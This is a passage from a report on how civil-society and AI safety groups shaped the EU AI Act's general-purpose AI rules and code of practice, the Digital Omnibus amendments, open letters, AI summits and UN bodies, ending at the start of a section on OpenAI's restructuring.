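The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. It regulated systems by their intended purpose, and a model that can write poems, code or legal advice has no single purpose. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the US AI safety group behind the 2023 pause letter, asked the EU that summer to cover these models. It argued that without such rules, the duties would fall on smaller firms that build products on a model, although only the model's developer could fix the model's faults.

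The first response came in November 2021, when the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council's talks, added a clause that would have left general-purpose systems largely outside the Act. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed duties for these systems instead. After ChatGPT made the subject politically urgent, Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding rules on "foundation models", its term for the large models that other products depend on. The Future Society, another AI safety group, proposed tiers of regulation, with the heaviest duties for the most capable models.

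Rights groups supported duties for developers of general-purpose models, but most of their demands concerned how AI is used. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, coordinated a coalition of more than 100 groups that campaigned mainly against live facial recognition in public places, predictive policing and the use of AI against migrants. The coalition also wanted organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk systems.

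In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct that companies would have to adopt, initially with no penalties for breaking them. France and Germany had developers to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral, which the former French digital minister Cédric O advised, argued that the law should regulate products and not the underlying models. For a few weeks it seemed possible that the whole Act would fail over the dispute.

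The negotiators reached a deal that December after a session of about 36 hours. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* lists these duties as evaluating the model, protecting it from cyber-attack, assessing and reducing its risks, and reporting serious incidents. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027, according to Gil Gasiola's *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise* (2025).

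Campaigners disagree about how good a result this was. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes most of the binding obligations as "severely watered down" and replaced by a voluntary code. That understates what survived, because the duties are law and a provider that ignores the code must still show the Commission that it complies by other means. But the duties are short and general. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to general-purpose AI entering the negotiations late, and notes that the code gives providers considerable discretion over how to comply.

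FLI did well on preference attainment. The original proposal contained none of what it wanted, while the final Act imposes binding duties in two tiers, despite opposition from three of the largest member states. How much FLI contributed to this outcome is less certain. It made its request more than a year before ChatGPT's release, which is evidence that it helped introduce the idea, but after the release Parliament had strong reasons of its own to act. Mistral's side also got part of what it wanted, since all the models Mistral had released by then fell below the threshold.

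### Who took part in writing the code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people joined online when the process opened on 30 September 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory counted almost 400 approved organisations. A little over 30 were model providers, 15 of them American, which were invited to special workshops. The other 350 or so included businesses, academics, publishers and non-profits. When the work ended, the AI Office sent a message, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thanking more than 1,400 stakeholders for over 1,600 responses. The message did not break down either total by sector.

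Such numbers are a poor guide to influence. Google told the Commission privately in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Those stakeholders did outnumber developers, but ordinary participants had little chance to speak. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, they could answer polls, submit written questions, complete a questionnaire on each draft, or ask to be one of ten preselected speakers at a meeting. Participants voted for each other's questions on a website, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting.

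Model providers had all of this and also met the chairs directly. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the separate meetings on the ground that providers were the code's main addressees. The Commission promised all participants high-level minutes, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the minutes never arrived.

Civil-society participants made several other complaints:

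- Deadlines were short, and the one for requesting a speaking slot could pass before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.
- The AI Office did not give out a full list of participants, which made it hard to find allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.
- Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends free expression, said officials told participants there that only minor changes were still possible.

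Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, which invited only providers to the workshops. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI safety, offered a better defence. He suggested seeing the arrangement as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

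Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published by Tech Policy Press days before the code came out, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote that leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and had exclusive access to the latest text. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in the European Policy Centre brief *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, also report that the process became less transparent from around the third draft. Overall, though, they are less critical than the campaigners. They think the Commission mostly managed an inclusive process skilfully, and they call the final code an acceptable compromise.

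Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture owned Intellera, and the policy centre's paying members included large technology companies. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings but also reviewed or summarised written submissions. An expert on conflicts of interest whom the campaigners consulted said such ties were politically awkward but not automatically a conflict.

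### What changed between the drafts

The most disputed question was which systemic risks a provider must always assess. The first draft listed six. The second separated mandatory "systemic risks" from "additional risks for consideration", and the third moved large-scale, illegal discrimination from the mandatory list to the optional one. Google and Microsoft had asked for this change in identical words in confidential lobby papers.

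In March 2025, 16 organisations and individuals sent the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, a letter published as CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They included Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's group 5Rights. The Future Society and Pour Demain also signed, though their main concern is the risks that had stayed on the mandatory list. The signatories objected that companies could now choose whether to look for child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and threats to fundamental rights. If a company chose not to, external evaluators would not check for these risks either.

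According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general-purpose AI code*, the drafters reasoned that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know all its uses, so the firms that build products on it should answer for violations of human rights. The signatories replied that the Act covers risks throughout a system's life and that some of these risks arise in training. The Act's definition of systemic risk also supported their case, because it mentions fundamental rights. Eight current and former MEPs, including some who had negotiated the Act, backed the signatories.

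The table follows six subjects through the last three drafts. It draws on Corporate Europe Observatory, Torchio and Goodger, and Gilbert + Tobin.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Optional | Not named |
| Other risks to fundamental rights | Optional | Optional, and only if foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities | Providers must consider whether they could be systemic |
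| External evaluation | Expected by default | Weaker | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included | Removed |
| Copyright in data obtained from others | Due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | Duties mostly limited to web crawling |

The final code always requires providers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks that could be systemic, considering fundamental rights among other things. Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the two-tier list. Gilbert + Tobin describes the result as a compromise, which seems more accurate because a company still decides whether discrimination by its model counts as a systemic risk.

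AI safety groups therefore kept what they cared about most, and rights groups recovered part of what they had lost. WITNESS, a human-rights group that works with video, had criticized the third draft in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* for retreating from default third-party evaluation, and the final version restored much of it. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei, an MEP who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Civil-society groups and MEPs made the same demand in separate letters in the same month. The Commission probably found it harder to ignore MEPs who had written the law than civil-society groups, but the groups had helped make the downgrade a public issue.

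The lobby papers are unusually good evidence of industry influence. The two companies asked for a specifically worded change, and the next draft contained it. The drafters might have reached the same view from their own reading of the Act, which links systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", but they would still have known that two of the firms whose signatures they needed wanted the change.

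The need for those signatures gave companies leverage that no non-profit had. A voluntary code would have been nearly worthless if the largest developers refused to sign it, and Meta and Google had both cast doubt on signing. Non-profits could only threaten to leave. Reporters Without Borders left, while others stayed because they feared an even weaker text. Canadian groups split over a similar choice about the October sprint. The US government also put pressure on the process in April 2025 with a letter opposing the code.

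*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Torchio and Goodger worry mainly that regulators may learn of a dangerous capability too late, because a company doesn't have to send its full report to the AI Office until it releases a model. The code also does little about models that a company uses internally. Torchio and Goodger want the next review, due by 2027, to require earlier reports and restore the protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge help from experts at FLI and Pour Demain, who presumably want the same changes.

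### Money, staff and the Council of Europe

Organisations that lobby the EU declare their spending in a transparency register. By October 2025, digital companies and their associations declared about €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta declared about €10 million, more than any other company. As in Washington, these sums cover lobbying on much more than AI. The register has no equivalent total for non-profits, because groups that represent no commercial interest declare their whole budget instead of their lobbying costs.

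Many civil-society groups had one or two people to follow the entire drafting of the code. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the large companies had more people on their policy teams than all the civil-society organisations combined. The source was anonymous and had an interest in the matter, but the claim would not surprise anyone familiar with the two sides' budgets.

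Ki and colleagues tried to find out what else limits civil society's influence. They compared the AI Act with a treaty negotiated at the same time by the Council of Europe, a 46-country human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, opened for signature in September 2024. It obliges states to protect human rights when public authorities use AI, but lets each state choose how to deal with private companies and exempts national security. Rights groups had opposed both concessions.

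Civil society formally had a better position in the treaty talks than in Brussels. Organisations could apply for observer status, which let them attend meetings, see documents and comment on drafts. They lost much of this access in early 2023, when the negotiating committee moved the drafting to a group open only to states. They could still formally take part in the plenary sessions, but only after governments had settled much of the text elsewhere.

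The students listed 17 people from civil-society organisations that had taken part in one or both processes, interviewed six of them, and sorted the answers by theme. The interviewees said that the technical discussions were hard to follow, that private companies dominated, and that money and time were short. They had found it easier to influence the agenda from outside, through publicity and public pressure, than to change wording from inside.

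Ki and colleagues argue that institutions are partly at fault for such difficulties, because they consult civil-society groups without giving them a real way to affect decisions. The more usual explanation is that the groups lack technical expertise. The experience with the code fits Ki and colleagues' argument, since Article 19 and the writers' council understood the drafts well enough to criticise individual clauses but lacked time with the drafters.

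Six interviews are a small basis for general conclusions, and the interviewees were chosen because they had taken part in the process. They can explain why participation was frustrating, but they can say much less about why other organisations never tried. The study also didn't compare their experience with that of smaller companies, some of which may have found the process just as closed.

### The Digital Omnibus

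On 19 November 2025, before most of the AI Act had begun to apply, the Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The package contained separate proposals on AI and on data protection. More than 120 civil-society organisations and trade unions, which had spent years asking for a stronger Act, were now defending the existing one and had already called on the Commission to abandon the plan.

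The European AI & Society Fund, which pools foundation money to give grants to public-interest groups working on AI, helped pay for the response. The fund's *Standing up for safeguards* asked other funders to support groups in Brussels and the member states, and to help them form alliances with climate and labour organisations that faced similar cuts to regulation. The alliances had a practical purpose, since few voters follow the AI Act's timetable, while trade unions have members in every country and care about software that helps employers hire and dismiss people.

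The groups wanted to keep the August 2026 start date for high-risk systems. They also opposed a proposal to end the public registration of systems that fall into a high-risk category but that their providers judge to be harmless. Without registration, outsiders could not find out that a company had exempted itself. Another dispute was over wider permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias.

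The advocacy groups failed to stop the EU from delaying the Act's high-risk duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU also postponed part of the duty to watermark AI-generated content.

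The other results were mixed. The groups saved the register, but FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says that providers who judge their own systems not to be high-risk face lighter registration. Companies gained wider permission to use sensitive data, though only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office received a larger role in enforcement.

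How much the groups lost depends on what would have happened without the Omnibus. Under the Act as it stood, the high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026, and by that standard the Omnibus was a clear defeat. But the law firm CMS points out that standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to start work. If the original date had stood, companies would have had few agreed ways to meet their duties, and many countries would have had nobody ready to enforce them. Rights groups could reply that the EU was rewarding its own delay, and that people refused a job or a loan by an algorithm will wait 16 months longer for protection.

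The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led the negotiations, called the ban on nudification apps a key part of Parliament's mandate in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

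The ban goes further than the March 2025 request from civil-society groups that developers assess their models for these two risks. It owes more to a scandal in January 2026 than to these groups. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were producing sexual images of real women and children in large numbers, and the scandal made a ban easy for politicians of every party to support. As with the US moratorium, concern for child safety won over legislators who did not want to regulate AI more generally.

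The Omnibus affected AI safety groups much less than rights groups. It postponed duties concerning hiring, credit and policing but kept the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Companies that had fought those rules in 2023 found them acceptable by 2026, since most had signed the code.

### Enforcement

Small organisations may achieve more through enforcement than drafting, because one well-chosen complaint can set a precedent. To prepare for enforcement, the European AI & Society Fund commissioned a report from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, another signatory of the March 2025 letter, on how groups could use the Act once it was in force. The Fund's *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* announced grants for organisations to test the Act's new accountability mechanisms, litigate, monitor and gather evidence. The Omnibus has delayed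 much of that work, because organisations cannot test duties on employers or police forces that do not apply until December 2027.

Groups can already complain to the European Ombudsman for free. She can investigate and embarrass the Commission, but she cannot overrule it. In February 2026, after a complaint from an MEP, she opened an inquiry into whether the code exempts providers from keeping records of energy use that the Act requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports another inquiry, into the transparency of AI standard-setting. Corporate Europe Observatory and the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU have also complained to her about the Commission's choice of Jim Hagemann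 Snabe as its AI envoy, because of his board positions and his shares in AI companies.

Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it can fine providers from August 2026. Torchio and Goodger doubted in 2025 that it had enough technical staff, and compared it unfavourably with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees. Unlike the British institute, the AI Office can demand access to models by law.

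## Open letters, summits and the United Nations

The AI Office can enforce EU rules on models that companies offer in Europe, but nobody has similar powers over frontier AI worldwide. AI safety groups that want global limits appeal to governments and companies through open letters, AI summits and the United Nations. These appeals have changed how officials talk about AI much more than they have changed the rules.

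### Four public statements

In its pause letter, published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

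No leading developer paused, and Musk launched a competitor, xAI, within months. But in April, 12 members of the European Parliament, including the two who led its work on the AI Act, wrote that they shared some of the signatories' concerns. They promised rules for very powerful AI and asked for a world summit. The letter had therefore reached people who were writing the AI Act, but it may not have changed the Act, since ChatGPT had already made such rules urgent.

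The Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. The signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These executives had not signed the pause letter, and the new statement did not require their companies to do anything.

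Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September. At Bletchley Park in November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the British government had changed its language before the statement von der Leyen quoted came out. Its account of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's meeting with the heads of the same three companies on 24 May already mentioned "existential threats". The companies' private access to the government may therefore explain the British shift just as well as the public statement does.

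The effect on rules was small. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest training runs, the closest any US rule came that year to what the signatories wanted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that nobody may do with AI and things that AI systems must never do. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the campaign. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent supporters. In the CIVICUS interview *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of the non-profit AI4NGO gives examples of both kinds of limit. The limits on use would cover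 nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The limits on behaviour would cover systems that improve themselves without permission or help people make weapons of mass destruction. The campaign combined two kinds of ban that Canadian rights groups and AI safety groups had proposed separately, but it left the final list to scientists and diplomats.

Wang also set out a timetable. A new UN scientific panel could define the red lines, governments could endorse early proposals at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva that July could widen the discussion. Governments would start negotiating a treaty by the end of the year. Both meetings took place, but by late November governments had come no closer to an agreement than the Paris Call. Canada signed the call, which has no clear means of enforcement.

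In October 2025 FLI published its statement on superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Unlike the fixed-length pause FLI had asked for in 2023, the prohibition had no end date. More than 100,000 people signed, among them Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

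AI safety groups went on to build a wider coalition. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, and so did organisations from outside the field, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These organisations can reach voters and legislators who would ignore a group concerned only with superintelligence.

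Some legislators now call for prohibition. British parliamentarians did so after briefings from ControlAI, and in November 2026 Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said Congress must pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was responding to warnings from engineers and scientists, most recently a post by Meta's chief AI officer, so FLI can claim only part of the credit. None of these demands has yet become law.

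### Why companies welcomed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

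OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Even so, the companies' response was much warmer than the one FLI had received in 2023.

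The letter drew broad support partly because its request was modest. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the signatories as wanting tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the drafters wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause and did not spell out the full danger. People who thought it was too early to slow down could therefore sign, and a company could endorse the text without changing its plans.

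The signatories also offered companies a way out of what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody competed. A company that had paused training in 2023, as FLI asked, would have lost ground to any rival that continued. A tool that slowed every company at once would prevent that loss.

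It was also harder for companies to dismiss the signatories as uninformed, because they included OpenAI's own chief scientist. The timing helped too, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

Non-profits may have contributed by keeping the idea of a slowdown under discussion for three years, but the signatories' personal comments suggest that recent advances in AI were a more direct cause. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, and Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities.

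The employees had addressed their request to the US government, which had less reason to welcome it. In June, Trump had signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the administration's approach as "adoption-first". In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined a White House accord on safety that was also voluntary. Controlling the pace of all frontier AI development would require some power over companies that refuse to cooperate, and the administration had avoided taking any.

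On 30 November, Amodei asked for the government to have that power at least temporarily. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks. He wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These proposals are closer to FLI's demands than anything the companies supported in 2023.

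In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries had asked for more immediate measures. They wanted an international body to oversee advanced AI, independent supervision of tests, and a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. They also wanted developers to physically disconnect powerful models from outside networks during testing. The Russian news report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) includes replies from two officials. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Act already gave enough protection. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing Carney's technology stability board. Both officials cited policies that were already in place or being planned, so neither reply is good evidence that the scientists changed anything.

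### Who got into the summits

The British government invited several dozen academic and civil-society organisations to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, including FLI and two groups more concerned with present harms, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. More than 100 organisations and individuals, among them the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit was closed and sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. The groups that attended had little opportunity to change the declaration, which governments had negotiated beforehand and published on the first day. On the second day, Sunak met a much smaller group, mainly governments and AI companies, which agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

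At the Seoul summit in May 2024, company executives joined the heads of government in an online session. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. The promise was voluntary, and no independent body was responsible for checking it. California and New York later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

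The French government took a broader approach for the Paris summit of February 2025. Several French organisations, including the online platform Make.org, the university Sciences Po and the National Digital Council, ran a consultation that drew more than 11,000 citizens and over 200 expert organisations. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) identifies three of the consultation's main concerns: setting thresholds for AI risk, holding companies to their commitments, and including civil society.

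About 60 countries signed the summit declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The signatories endorsed an inclusive approach with many kinds of participants, which broadly matches the third concern. The declaration was weak on the other two. The signatories only noted the voluntary commitments companies had made at earlier summits, and they set no risk thresholds and no penalties for breaking those commitments. The French hosts had planned the summit around AI in the public interest, so the consultation may not have caused the wording on inclusion. British officials complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

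Civil-society groups did more detailed work around the summit, but too late to influence the declaration. On 11 February, the last day, The Future Society, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique and other non-profits presented the consultation's results at an official side event. The 61 participants submitted proposals, which the organisers condensed to 15 and then to ten. Between 15 and 25 February, 44 organisations ranked the ten, giving ten points to their first choice, nine to their second, and so on.

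Legally binding "red lines" ranked highest, averaging 7.25 points, followed by compulsory independent audits at 6.52. Regular AI summits came last at 3.16. The ten averages add up to about 49 instead of the 55 that complete rankings would give, so some organisations left items out. The organisers recruited respondents through their own networks and acknowledge that the sample is modest. Seven months later, The Future Society helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which suggests that the exercise influenced campaigners more than governments.

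The Paris summit produced some things that non-profits could use. Jeanmaire and colleagues mention three, none of which can require a company to do anything: the Current AI foundation, observatories to study AI's effects on work, and a public ranking of AI models' energy use.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, civil society had more chances to take part, mostly in events alongside the official programme. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and non-profits that works on human rights online, had set up a project with a centre at the National Law University Delhi to give academics and civil society more influence at the summit, according to the Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review*. Their private forum on 16 February drew close to 300 people, and a public meeting the next day drew more than 400 from over 55 countries, the Initiative's *MAP AI Phase One* reports.

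These numbers are evidence of access but not of influence. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration, which formally recognised the value of involving many kinds of participants. But Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* concludes that those outside governments and companies had little ability to set the agenda, and compares the summits to trade shows. One of its co-authors works at the Delhi centre, so this judgement comes from people who had tried to improve matters from within.

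Companies have meanwhile gained access to political leaders that non-profits cannot match. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7. The next month a UN agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state, heads of UN agencies, and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

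### The UN's panel, dialogue and Security Council

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025, neither of which can make rules. A scientific panel assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all 193 member states a place to discuss it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions of the world. Its co-chairs are Bengio, who has signed many of the AI safety groups' letters, and Ressa, who announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In its first report, published in July 2026, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. It reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that methods for controlling AI agents were falling behind the agents' abilities.

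Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. Wang had hoped the panel would define red lines as a step towards a treaty, and their decision ruled that out, at least for that year. It probably also protected the panel, because a government that disliked a recommended ban could have used it as a reason to reject the evidence.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that received more than 1,500 written submissions. Non-profits could submit their views and attend, and some used the occasion to announce their own work. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, launched a public record of how organisations put responsible AI into practice.

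In their submissions, governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop the skills, institutions and infrastructure they need for AI, while most other kinds of participants ranked safety first. A poorer country may reasonably worry more about having no AI industry than about loss of control over AI built elsewhere, so AI safety groups that want a global treaty will need to offer such countries something besides restrictions.

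Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which experts disagreed about the meeting's value. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, to shape global AI policy. Others found the talks abstract. The dialogue's next meeting is in New York in May 2027, but it currently has no mandate to continue after that.

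On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and warned that AI could be a danger to all, according to the Associated Press. The council can impose obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had already briefed the council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. The day after the 2026 briefing, FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre responded to world leaders' speeches at the UN. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. Leaders were by then using much of the language that FLI had promoted for three years, but they had not agreed on measures to match it.

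### Who is missing

Most civil-society organisations take no part in these efforts. In *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, CIVICUS, a global alliance of such organisations, reports that only 17% of the members who responded to its survey said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third said they would like to, and nearly half did no such work.

The survey had 293 responses, so 17% is about 50 organisations. CIVICUS's *Introduction and Methodology* explains that the researchers also interviewed seven experts and held a focus group with eight representatives of civil-society organisations. Only CIVICUS members could take the survey, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the figure for the whole membership may be lower. The result does not apply to civil society worldwide, and it does not measure whether these organisations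 achieved anything.

The survey is more useful for explaining why groups stay out. Among the obstacles, 45% of respondents named secrecy about when and how governments and companies use AI, and 38% named secrecy about how the systems work. A Ugandan organisation said it lacked the expertise to argue its case and the money to attend conferences. A group in Afghanistan avoided the subject because of restrictions and security concerns. Travel costs and visa rules keep many groups from the Global South out of the AI summits and the UN dialogue. Some cannot always join online instead, because their internet connections are poor or expensive. A Jordanian organisation said language was also a barrier.

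Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, who works on AI policy in India, told CIVICUS that money also determines which arguments are heard. In her experience, funders readily support work on guardrails, red lines and AI safety institutes, but lose interest in researchers who ask whether the police or welfare offices should use AI at all. This is one person's account, but it suggests that more funding for civil society could still leave some positions without an advocate.

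Governments often give civil-society organisations no formal way to take part in AI governance. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which a South African think tank compiles, found working mechanisms for their participation in only 36 of 135 countries (27%). The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* also reports that overall scores average 55 out of 100 in the Global North and 27 in the Global South.

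The second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* adds a measure of civil-society participation (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026). Researchers in each country check whether the government consulted civil society when drafting its national AI policy, whether the policy provides for continuing participation or oversight, and whether any such mechanism currently operates. They combine the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

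This score hardly affects a country's rank. The index has five equally weighted dimensions, and the new indicator makes up 10% of one of them, or 2% of the total before any penalty for governments that misuse AI. A country could therefore exclude civil society completely and still do well. The researchers rely on public documents from November 2023 to September 2025 and check only whether a mechanism exists, so a consultation can earn credit even if officials ignore every submission. The indicator would also miss unequal access like that seen in the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

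Brazil, which has the highest score in Latin America, is CIVICUS's main example of successful advocacy in the Global South. Civil-society groups there opposed an early AI bill that favoured industry and placed few duties on companies, and legislators took up a stricter, risk-based one. CIVICUS gives the groups much of the credit. But the stricter bill had not yet become law when CIVICUS published its findings in 2026, and companies had stepped up their lobbying against it.

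## OpenAI's restructuring and its subpoenas to non-profits

While the groups in the earlier cases mostly wanted new laws, the non-profits that opposed OpenAI's restructuring relied on charity law, which state officials could already enforce. OpenAI gave up its plan to remove its non-profit board from control, but it ended the limits on what investors could earn. In the same year, it subpoenaed several of the groups that had criticised it.

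### A charity in control of a company

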